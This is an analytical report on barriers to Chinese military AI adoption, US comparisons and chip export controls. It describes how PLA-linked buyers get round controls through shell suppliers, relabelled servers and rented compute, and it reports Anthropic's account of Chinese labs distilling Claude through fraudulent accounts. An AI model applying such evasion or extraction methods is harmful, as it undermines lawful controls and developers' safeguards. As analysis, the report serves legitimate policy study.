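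The count covers a single industry, so it doesn't show how common cheating is across PLA procurement. Sun describes falsified bidding materials as fairly common there but gives no figures. Stricter enforcement should improve quality over time, but it can also slow purchasing. A procurement officer who has watched colleagues go to prison may prefer a familiar state-owned supplier and want many sign-offs before buying.

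### What cheap experiments can do

China's civilian industry is the best reason to think the PLA can overcome much of this. The PLA doesn't have to invent good drones or language models, because Chinese companies already sell them in competitive markets. Sun argues that when everyone can download the same model, firms compete on how quickly they can adapt and install it, which favours small private companies.

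Failed projects also cost little. The vendors' disclosed contracts in CSET's study cost about as much in total as one modern fighter jet. Making many attempts protects against failure in a way that having a conglomerate spend ten years on a single design does not. If each of 50 independent attempts at a problem has only a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent.

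The PLA also buys AI from universities. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study on AI "kill webs" that would adjust to changes during a battle at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Six days is too short to run a tender, so the PLA was presumably interested before the study came out.

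Some commercial products need little adaptation for military use. JOUAV, a Chengdu company with customers in 40 countries, sells drones that take off vertically and software that combines data from thermal sensors. Defense One points out that civilians on a fishing boat could use them to find other ships at night, well beyond the horizon. This would give the PLA more surveillance at sea without a new weapons programme, but the crew would still need a secure way to report a sighting to a missile unit before the target moved.

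Cheap experiments therefore help most with tools that one unit can use by itself, such as a translation program, a reconnaissance drone or a cyber range. For these, the PLA can buy more of what works. A kill chain needs many tools to work together, so the 92 percent chance of finding one good ship detector doesn't help if the detector can't send its results to a missile brigade. The PLA also has to recognise which of its 50 attempts succeeded, which takes honest tests and reports.

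A newcomer's product can enter military service. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold its TB-001 combat drone to the Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to McFaul and colleagues, this is one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Tengden had a founder from the state aircraft industry and money from local governments, advantages that most of the other 242 repeat-winning vendors probably lack.

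## Are the barriers higher than America's, and will better AI remove them?

A barrier hurts China strategically only if the United States lacks it or overcomes it sooner. The PLA is probably worse off than the US military in combat data and honest reporting, and clearly better off in manufacturing. The two are closer on procurement and testing than many American accounts suggest. Better AI should lower several of China's barriers within a few years, mainly those that consist of tedious work.

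### The drone that units left behind

The most detailed account of American barriers is Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). Steckler is a former Army aviation officer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The study sorts the barriers into eight kinds (technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight) and uses autonomous drones as its case study.

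In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its commander told Steckler that this raised mission success from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat the idea with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Junior leaders had few ways to report the problem, and the Army promoted people who reported success. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

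American officers also hide bad news. But Steckler can publish this story, and auditors, journalists and members of Congress can ask about it. A Chinese officer who published a similar story would risk their career. Even with this openness, the Army took about a decade to give up.

Steckler relies on personal experience and fairly few interviews, so the study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Still, no one outside China has evidence nearly as good about a PLA missile brigade. Studies of the two countries therefore often compare American practice with Chinese plans. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, for example, describes China's system as built to spread AI at scale, but its main data are CSET's contract awards, which show what the PLA bought, not what its units use. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint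 Breeds Lethality*, credits China with faster decisions and more tolerance for risk, but acknowledges inferring this from outside because the institutions are opaque.

### Two decades of war data

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, lists "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of operations among America's advantages. China has nothing comparable. But much of that data comes from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who had no navy, and the US military has trouble using what it has. According to Steckler, the manager of an Army AI project told reporters in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A Navy official said that the fleet captured only a tiny share of the data its warships produced.

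*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) adds that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers don't give it the rights. Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. In May 2021, the department had already ordered them to keep such catalogues, which suggests that the earlier order didn't work well.

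The 2026 war with Iran gave the United States more relevant experience. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, with help from the Maven Smart System, a platform that finds and ranks targets. An American intelligence official quoted by Steckler said image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. There is no comparable public evidence for the PLA.

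Those numbers measure only speed. In 2024 Army tests, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, and Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public figure. Faster targeting also did not win the war. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, points out in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and that Washington had not achieved its objectives. The United States has learned a lot about using AI against a much weaker opponent, but only some of it would carry over to a war with China.

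### Buying, building and testing

American procurement also has a valley of death. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while many of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had to use the military services' existing contracts, and that a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

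Hegseth's strategy is meant to speed up adoption. It requires the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive rules not set by law. It also starts seven "pace-setting projects", including one on AI agents for battle management, with first demonstrations due in July 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. Certifying that software is safe to put on a military network can still take 12 to 18 months. The PLA's quick, cheap contracts compare well with this, but there is little evidence that the PLA is any better than the American military at spreading a successful trial across the force.

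Manufacturing is China's clearest advantage. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the American commercial market and over 80 percent of the world market. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons can't use Chinese components. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. One exception is a very small American company that won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was flying in combat within a year. But Steckler expects that even in a total war, which would remove most political and bureaucratic barriers, the United States couldn't quickly produce parts that its industry doesn't already make.

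The United States began with a large lead in testing but has given up some of it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that independently tests weapons. Steckler puts the staff cut at nearly 74 percent, and Kane and Chaudhry put it at about half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that he worries the PLA might field unreliable systems because it feels behind or because Xi has ordered them. That is plausible, but the American military now faces pressure from the top to field AI early too. In January 2026 Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

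American commanders probably have more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse AI tools. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. The delay slowed adoption, but it also meant that someone with authority had asked whether the software was ready. The US military also limits how much it delegates. Its pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A major war would probably shorten those waits. The PLA might loosen its rules too, although the party would fear disloyal generals most during a war.

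### What is a seven-month lead worth?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that the two countries are competing to adopt AI but are not in an arms race, which academics define as two rivals driving each other's military spending above normal levels. In the 2025 interview, he cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race", but the Pentagon's latest budget request includes only $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure out of $1.5 trillion, or about 0.3 percent. Other AI spending is scattered through the budget, so the true share is higher and hard to measure.

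Scharre says that if American AI companies are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and the US military is five to ten years behind the companies, the companies' lead "means nothing". The age of the AI a military uses is roughly its country's lag behind the best models plus the time the military takes to adopt them. If American forces take 60 months, and the PLA starts seven months behind but takes 53, both use AI that is about 60 months old. If both took one month, the Americans' AI would be one month old and the PLA's eight. The lead in models therefore matters more as militaries adopt AI faster, and Hegseth's 30-day rule would make Scharre's argument much weaker if the department ever met it.

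Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, the kind the PLA can run on closed networks, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. *How far behind are open models?* puts their lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure is probably the better guide for the PLA, because no developer has trained a model on the PLA's classified problems.

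Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's April AI Index, which found a 2.7 percent difference between the top American and Chinese models. A small difference in scores can still take months to close. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that figures in months are also rough, because models arrive in jumps and the result depends on the week of measurement.

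China's lag affects its own barriers less than the overall rate of progress does. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the same index since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China stays less than a year behind, by the end of 2027 the PLA should be able to download models about as good as the best American ones of December 2026. It won't always have the hardware to use them. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models run about 30 percent worse on the small processors that drones carry than in the laboratory.

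### Barriers likely to fade

Incompatible software should become a much smaller problem. By December 2026 the best AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and writing software to translate between two message formats is often a smaller job than that. Agents working in parallel could write this software for tools that were bought separately, and repair it whenever one tool changes. But they can't recover information that an old radio never transmitted, and a senior officer still has to give them access to both systems.

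Better AI should also make paper logs and unlabelled archives less of an obstacle, although it can't supply labels that nobody ever knew. Suppose the PLA has a million old records and a clerk needs five minutes to read and label each one. Labelling them all would take about 83,000 hours, or some 40 years of work for one person. If a model labels them instead and clerks check 2,000 records to estimate its error rate, the checking takes under 170 hours. The PLA wouldn't need the best model for this. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects open models to spread fastest in repetitive work like this.

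Better AI should also improve weak staff work. Decision support software can draft orders, check whether a battalion has enough fuel for its route and flag when two units plan to use the same bridge. A weak staff gains more from this than a good one, so the software may help the PLA more than the US military.

### Barriers likely to last

Better AI can't give the PLA records from fighting a modern war, because the PLA hasn't fought one. It can simulate a more varied and unpredictable enemy in exercises, which would help a good deal, but the simulation would still be a guess at how a real enemy would fight.

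Fear of reporting failure will probably last too, because it comes from how people who report it are treated. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre described VRYAN, a system Soviet intelligence built in the 1980s to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its officers by how much they reported, so they filed bogus information, which the system used to make its predictions. A modern model could catch some false reports, for instance by comparing the flying hours a unit claims with the fuel it used. But someone powerful would have to want the false reports found, and the officers with the most to hide may control the fuel records.

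Software also can't settle who has the authority to act on its advice. To protect itself, the party limits what commanders may approve alone, and it would still have that reason if the software were more accurate.

### Barriers that could go either way

Officers may come to trust AI as it improves, or trust it too much. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries, operating largely in automatic mode, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot was a narrow system that had been tested for decades, and its operators had learned to accept its output. A language model that is right 99 times out of 100 and gives fluent explanations could be harder to doubt when it is wrong, especially for officers with no combat experience to judge it by.

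Testing could get easier, since AI agents can write thousands of test cases and look for weaknesses around the clock. But models now change every few months, so there is also more to test. The outcome depends mainly on whether leaders wait for the results, and neither Beijing nor Washington has given much reason to think they will.

It is just as uncertain whether better AI will help the PLA spread successful trials. If agents make tools easier to adapt, a model that works at one naval base could reach 30 others without a large engineering team. But each base could also build its own version, leaving the PLA with more software and no common system. A strong central office could prevent this if its head stays in the job long enough.

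Better AI could also either raise or lower the barrier of computing power. More efficient models need fewer chips for a given task, but a force that runs thousands of agents all day needs many more, and foreign governments have some influence over how many China gets.

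## How much do chip export controls hold back Chinese military AI?

Chip export controls probably hold back Chinese AI companies a good deal and the PLA somewhat less. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and it is hard to smuggle that many. Running a model that someone else has trained takes far fewer, and PLA units have kept finding suppliers. The controls therefore affect the military mainly by limiting the quality of the models that Chinese companies release.

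### From a chip to a missile brigade

If Washington refuses a licence for 1,000 chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, the refusal weakens a Chinese missile brigade only under several conditions. The buyer must be unable to smuggle the chips, find them in old stock or rent time on them, and Chinese-made chips must be a poor substitute. The shortage must then lead to a worse model, a later one or fewer copies of it. Finally, the PLA must have been otherwise ready to use the better model.

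The chain can break at any of these points, and the last is easy to forget. If a headquarters takes 20 minutes to pass on a ship's position, faster chips will save the brigade a few seconds at most.

A chip shortage can affect the PLA directly, when a unit can't get enough chips for its own servers, or indirectly, when a company such as DeepSeek has too few chips and releases a weaker model than it otherwise would have. The difference matters because a military unit and an AI company need very different numbers of chips.

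### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips bound for China and refusing those licences by default. It also restricted the software for designing such chips, the machines for making them and the parts for those machines. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips* explains that the US claims authority over chips made in other countries because all high-end chips have some connection to American technology.

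The export controls were meant to do more than keep chips from the PLA. According to *Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, they were meant to limit China's progress in microelectronics for the foreseeable future. A ban on military buyers alone would have been hard to enforce, since China's policy of military-civil fusion is supposed to blur the line between civilian and military buyers.

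The first rules left a large gap because they covered only chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so the company slowed their data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS later concluded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). BIS closed the gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

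Since then, Washington has both tightened and loosened the rules. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for it case by case. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, as Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*.

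Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so the United States needs its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

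Chinese factories had already bought many of those older machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a single layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error, which reduces the share of chips that work. In a hypothetical example, a factory using silicon wafers with room for 60 large chips would get 18 working chips per wafer if 30 percent worked, and 45 if 75 percent did. Equipment controls are also easier to enforce than chip controls. A smuggler can put chips in a suitcase, but a lithography machine can be the size of a bus and needs regular visits from the maker's engineers.

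### Renting what you can't buy

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they couldn't buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore use Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia without the chips entering China. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it still needed Senate approval.

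BIS then acted by itself, issuing a rule that it describes as a way to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The Commerce Secretary thinks chips sent to those countries are unusually likely to end up elsewhere (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

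According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.

This rule probably has little direct effect on the PLA, because a military that wants AI on closed networks is unlikely to send classified satellite images to a rented server in Malaysia. Its stated purpose, in the text Johnson quotes, is to make it harder for companies to "train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.) If the rule weakens the PLA, it will be by slowing the companies whose models the PLA downloads.

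### What PLA units have asked for

In its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China was trying to evade the controls to get the chips it needs to bring AI into its military. The Commission, which Congress created to study the security risks of trade with China, called the gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to American controls.

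The Commission judged that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still trail the best from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The Commission also found China behind in top-end chip manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software. Most AI engineers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Moving a working program to a Huawei chip can mean rewriting and retesting parts of it, which gives a PLA unit with a six-month contract a reason to ask for Nvidia chips.

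PLA-linked organisations repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's report on the Commission's findings. More recently, Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence" and under American sanctions, bought H200s and rented computing power.

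The most detailed public evidence comes from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study of more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was to supply the PLA's National University of Defense Technology with a cluster of 474 computers.

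These are counts of records, and one record may cover two chips or 2,000. Some date from before the controls, when buying an A100 was legal, and a request doesn't prove that a chip arrived. Reuters found in 2025 that PLA affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips, but it also couldn't tell whether they had stockpiled them before the controls (Taipei Times, 2025). WireScreen describes the buyers as "operational, not academic" units, but its largest contract went to a university.

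It does have good examples of operational buyers. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program that doesn't use AI. Advanced chips are useful for many kinds of military computing, so the PLA would want them even if it lost interest in language models.

The records also show how the PLA gets round the controls. Buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. The 374 suppliers included shell companies with a single employee, and at least one firm that switched from food trading to chip distribution on the day it changed its name. The PLA's logistics force instead signed a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on chips in a Chinese company's data centre. The November 2026 rule concerns the supply of chips to data centres, so it does little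 about chips already running in one inside China.

The evidence on universities is thinner. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, often hiding them inside large mixed orders. But the stated uses were civilian, such as medical AI and managing a communications platform, and the military links were mostly indirect. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, wanted chips to control a container terminal remotely, and it has also supplied a design institute that belongs to a state shipbuilder.

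### What Nvidia says

Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion in total that used restricted Nvidia chips. This is much more than anything in the PLA records, but it includes civilian projects and the value of buildings, cables and ordinary servers. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the military's access to restricted chips, though it is good evidence that such chips get past the controls.

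Nvidia says the controls have effectively shut it out of China's AI data-centre market. That is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter, although it may be true of the period since those shipments stopped. An Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*) that it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called concerns about military use overblown. The company is right that this dependence would be risky for the PLA, but the tenders show that some units were willing to accept the risk. WireScreen does not assert that Nvidia knew about the purchases.

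The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials are investigating for supplying Chinese customers. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in deals and that some of the chips may have gone on to China. A *Fortune* commentary republished in ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) goes further, claiming that Chinese companies and the military obtained $10 billion of restricted chips. Johnson's wording fits the public evidence better. Huang told Congress on 1 December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. That could be true even if Chinese customers used the chips, because renting chips to them abroad was legal until November.

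### 104 days to train, one server to run

How many chips does the PLA need? A simple calculation gives a rough answer. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If 1,000 chips each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁷ a second and finish in 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. That is 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported in 2024 for its V3 model, which was similar in size.

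Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹⁰ here. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a server with eight chips handles 8 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 10,000 tokens a second. At that rate, it could process a 5,000-word intelligence report and write a 500-word summary about 118,000 times a day.

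| Job | Chips | Time or output |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model from scratch | 1,000 | 104 days |
| Train it from scratch | 56 | about 5 years |
| Adjust it using a billion tokens of military text | 8 | about 21 hours |
| Run it | 8 | 10,000 tokens a second |
| Run it | 56 | 70,000 tokens a second |

C4ADS found the 56 chips in university purchases over six and a half months, though some were slower than the chips assumed here. They would be nearly useless for training a large model, but they could serve many headquarters.

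The PLA mostly wants to run models that others have trained, so it needs few enough chips that it could smuggle them in. Suppose it wanted 10,000 AI agents working at once, each handling 50 tokens a second, for a total of 500,000 tokens a second. If each eight-chip server handled 10,000 tokens a second, the PLA would need 50 servers, or 400 chips. If long documents and the need for quick answers cut each server's output to a tenth, it would need 4,000 chips. That is a large purchase, but far fewer chips than a leading AI company uses.

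The exemption in the November rule looks generous by the same arithmetic. A data centre that kept its Chinese business just under the threshold could still provide about 757 H100s, enough to train the example model in about 138 days or run it at nearly 950,000 tokens a second. The threshold looks low only when compared with the largest training runs, since a run 100 times bigger than the example would take 100,000 chips for 104 days.

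The calculation leaves out memory, which can be the tighter limit. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. If the example model has 700 billion parameters in total, at one byte each, it needs 700 gigabytes. That is more than the 640 gigabytes on eight H100s, but it fits in the 1,128 on eight H200s. A shortage of good memory therefore makes even running a model more expensive. The PLA could use more servers, or a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

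Higher prices also hurt the PLA less than they hurt companies. Suppose an eight-chip server costs $300,000 and smuggling doubles the price. The PLA pays an extra $15 million for its 50 servers, which it would hardly notice. A company that needs 100,000 chips pays an extra $3.75 billion, and it might not find a smuggler who can supply that many.

### The case for the controls

The best argument for chip controls is therefore about China's total computing power more than the PLA's own purchases. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The tighter one enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and ends H200 sales.

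| American computing power as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production does badly | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Tighter controls make a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 China's own factories matter about as much. The United States ends up five times ahead whether controls are loose and Chinese production is poor, or controls are tight and Chinese production is good. These scenarios rest on many assumptions, but they suggest that the controls have the most effect over the next two or three years, when the Pentagon worries most about Taiwan.

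A wider gap in computing power would probably have a modest effect on Chinese models, which have stayed only about seven months behind American ones with a fraction of the computing power. Chinese labs partly make up the difference through efficient engineering and by training on the output of American models. A delay of a few months in developing a model also matters little if the PLA then takes years to put it into service.

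That could change if AI begins to do most of the work of developing new AI. A lab with 12 times the computing power could then run many more automated researchers, and a lead of a few months might grow. Rhodium Group describes this as the central disagreement in Washington. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls think the period before AI reaches that point is short and decisive. Huang and his allies expect more ordinary progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. The disagreement is unresolved, but the possibility of automated AI research is the strongest reason to think the controls will matter more to the PLA in 2028 than they do now.

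WireScreen also found direct evidence that the controls cause the PLA trouble, including failed tenders and suppliers who couldn't deliver. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, concludes that the rules created friction and shortages without cutting off access. A unit that gets its chips a year late, from a company that used to trade food and can't offer a warranty, is still worse off. WireScreen doesn't measure how much these problems set the PLA back, and a failed tender may only mean that the unit tried again with another supplier.

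The Commission's findings deserve some caution because its mandate is to look for security risks in trade with China. It can cite the gap in computing power as proof that the controls work, and smuggling as proof that Washington should tighten them. Both claims may well be true, but the Commission would probably not have recommended looser rules whatever it found about chips.

### What the controls miss

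Many military uses of AI don't need the chips that export controls cover. The warship detector trained on 608 pictures could run on an ordinary gaming card. Drones and missiles carry small, low-power processors, many of which Chinese factories can make on older production lines, so controls on data-centre chips do almost nothing to stop a drone from recognising a ship.

China's leaders also seem more interested in using AI widely than in having the best model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was not to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can (Chan 2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise describes China as concentrating on deployment, partly because it recognizes its own constraints. Open-weight models help because they make AI cheap to install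 in factories and logistics networks (USCC staff paper *Two Loops*, 2026), and in military warehouses as well.

Chinese chips are also better at running models than at training them. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* notes that DeepSeek has published tools for running its models on Huawei hardware, but that training on it still looks more fragile. One chip failure during a 104-day training run can hold up thousands of other chips, while if a chip fails in a server that answers questions, another server can take over.

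Beijing can also reallocate chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, relays a report that DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. The source is weak and the plan may slip. But 1 percent of those chips would be 1,600, enough for 200 servers. Even at half the speed assumed above, these servers would run the example model at a million tokens a second. The PLA can be well supplied even if China is short of chips, provided the party gives it priority. Companies with lower priority would then have fewer chips for training the models that the PLA uses.

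For these reasons, the objection that controls miss military use is largely right about the PLA's present needs, but it is weaker for work that takes a lot of computing. Some PLA theorists hope for an AI that learns to command by fighting millions of simulated battles against itself, which would need many more chips than one that summarises reports. Giving every company-sized unit its own AI agents would also take many more chips.

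### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

American chip companies worry most that the controls push China to build the industry that Washington wants to prevent. A company in Shenzhen that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Without Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei and help Huawei find the faults in that software.

There is good evidence that Chinese policy shifted toward self-reliance. According to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the German research institute MERICS, earlier official plans for AI still called for international cooperation. By April 2025, Xi was calling for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. A CSIS paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how Chinese firms and officials set out to replace American and allied technology throughout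 the chip supply chain, and calls this an unintended consequence of the controls. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a later report with a similar conclusion.

But China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Many Chinese companies had resisted this policy because foreign chips were better, and the controls gave them a reason to go along with it. Selling to China again might not reverse this. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, and Rhodium Group describes Beijing as deliberately giving up American chips to build its own industry.

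Restrictions on chips and on chipmaking machines also have different effects. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market, but if Huawei and SMIC can't get the machines either, they can't make enough chips to supply it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can still play a critical role, provided the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative. The $3 billion in projects that Reuters counted suggests the United States hasn't met the first condition. Whether it will meet the second is still uncertain and depends heavily on decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments.

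A PLA planner would probably want Chinese chips even if Nvidia's were cheap and legal. A war over Taiwan would end American deliveries on the first day, and it could also stop production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. Servers already in China would keep running, but the PLA would have to replace any that broke from its own stock or from Chinese factories.

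## Can outsiders withhold models, money, skills and research?

Outsiders can slow the Chinese AI companies whose models the PLA uses, but most restrictions on models, money and research do little to make integration or scaling harder. For example, if a missile brigade can't read the Navy's radar data, blocking American investment in a Beijing start-up doesn't make that problem harder to fix. Restrictions on people with practical military experience target the PLA's weaknesses more directly.

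### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is more controversial.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

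If each exchange is assumed to contain 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example, so distillation can't replace ordinary training. It supplies good examples of difficult work, such as fixing a large program step by step. Producing those examples would otherwise take skilled people or a lot of computing power.

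Anthropic argues that foreign labs can pass these abilities on to military and intelligence systems. This is true, especially if the labs publish the finished model for anyone to download. But Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to stop them as well as a security one.

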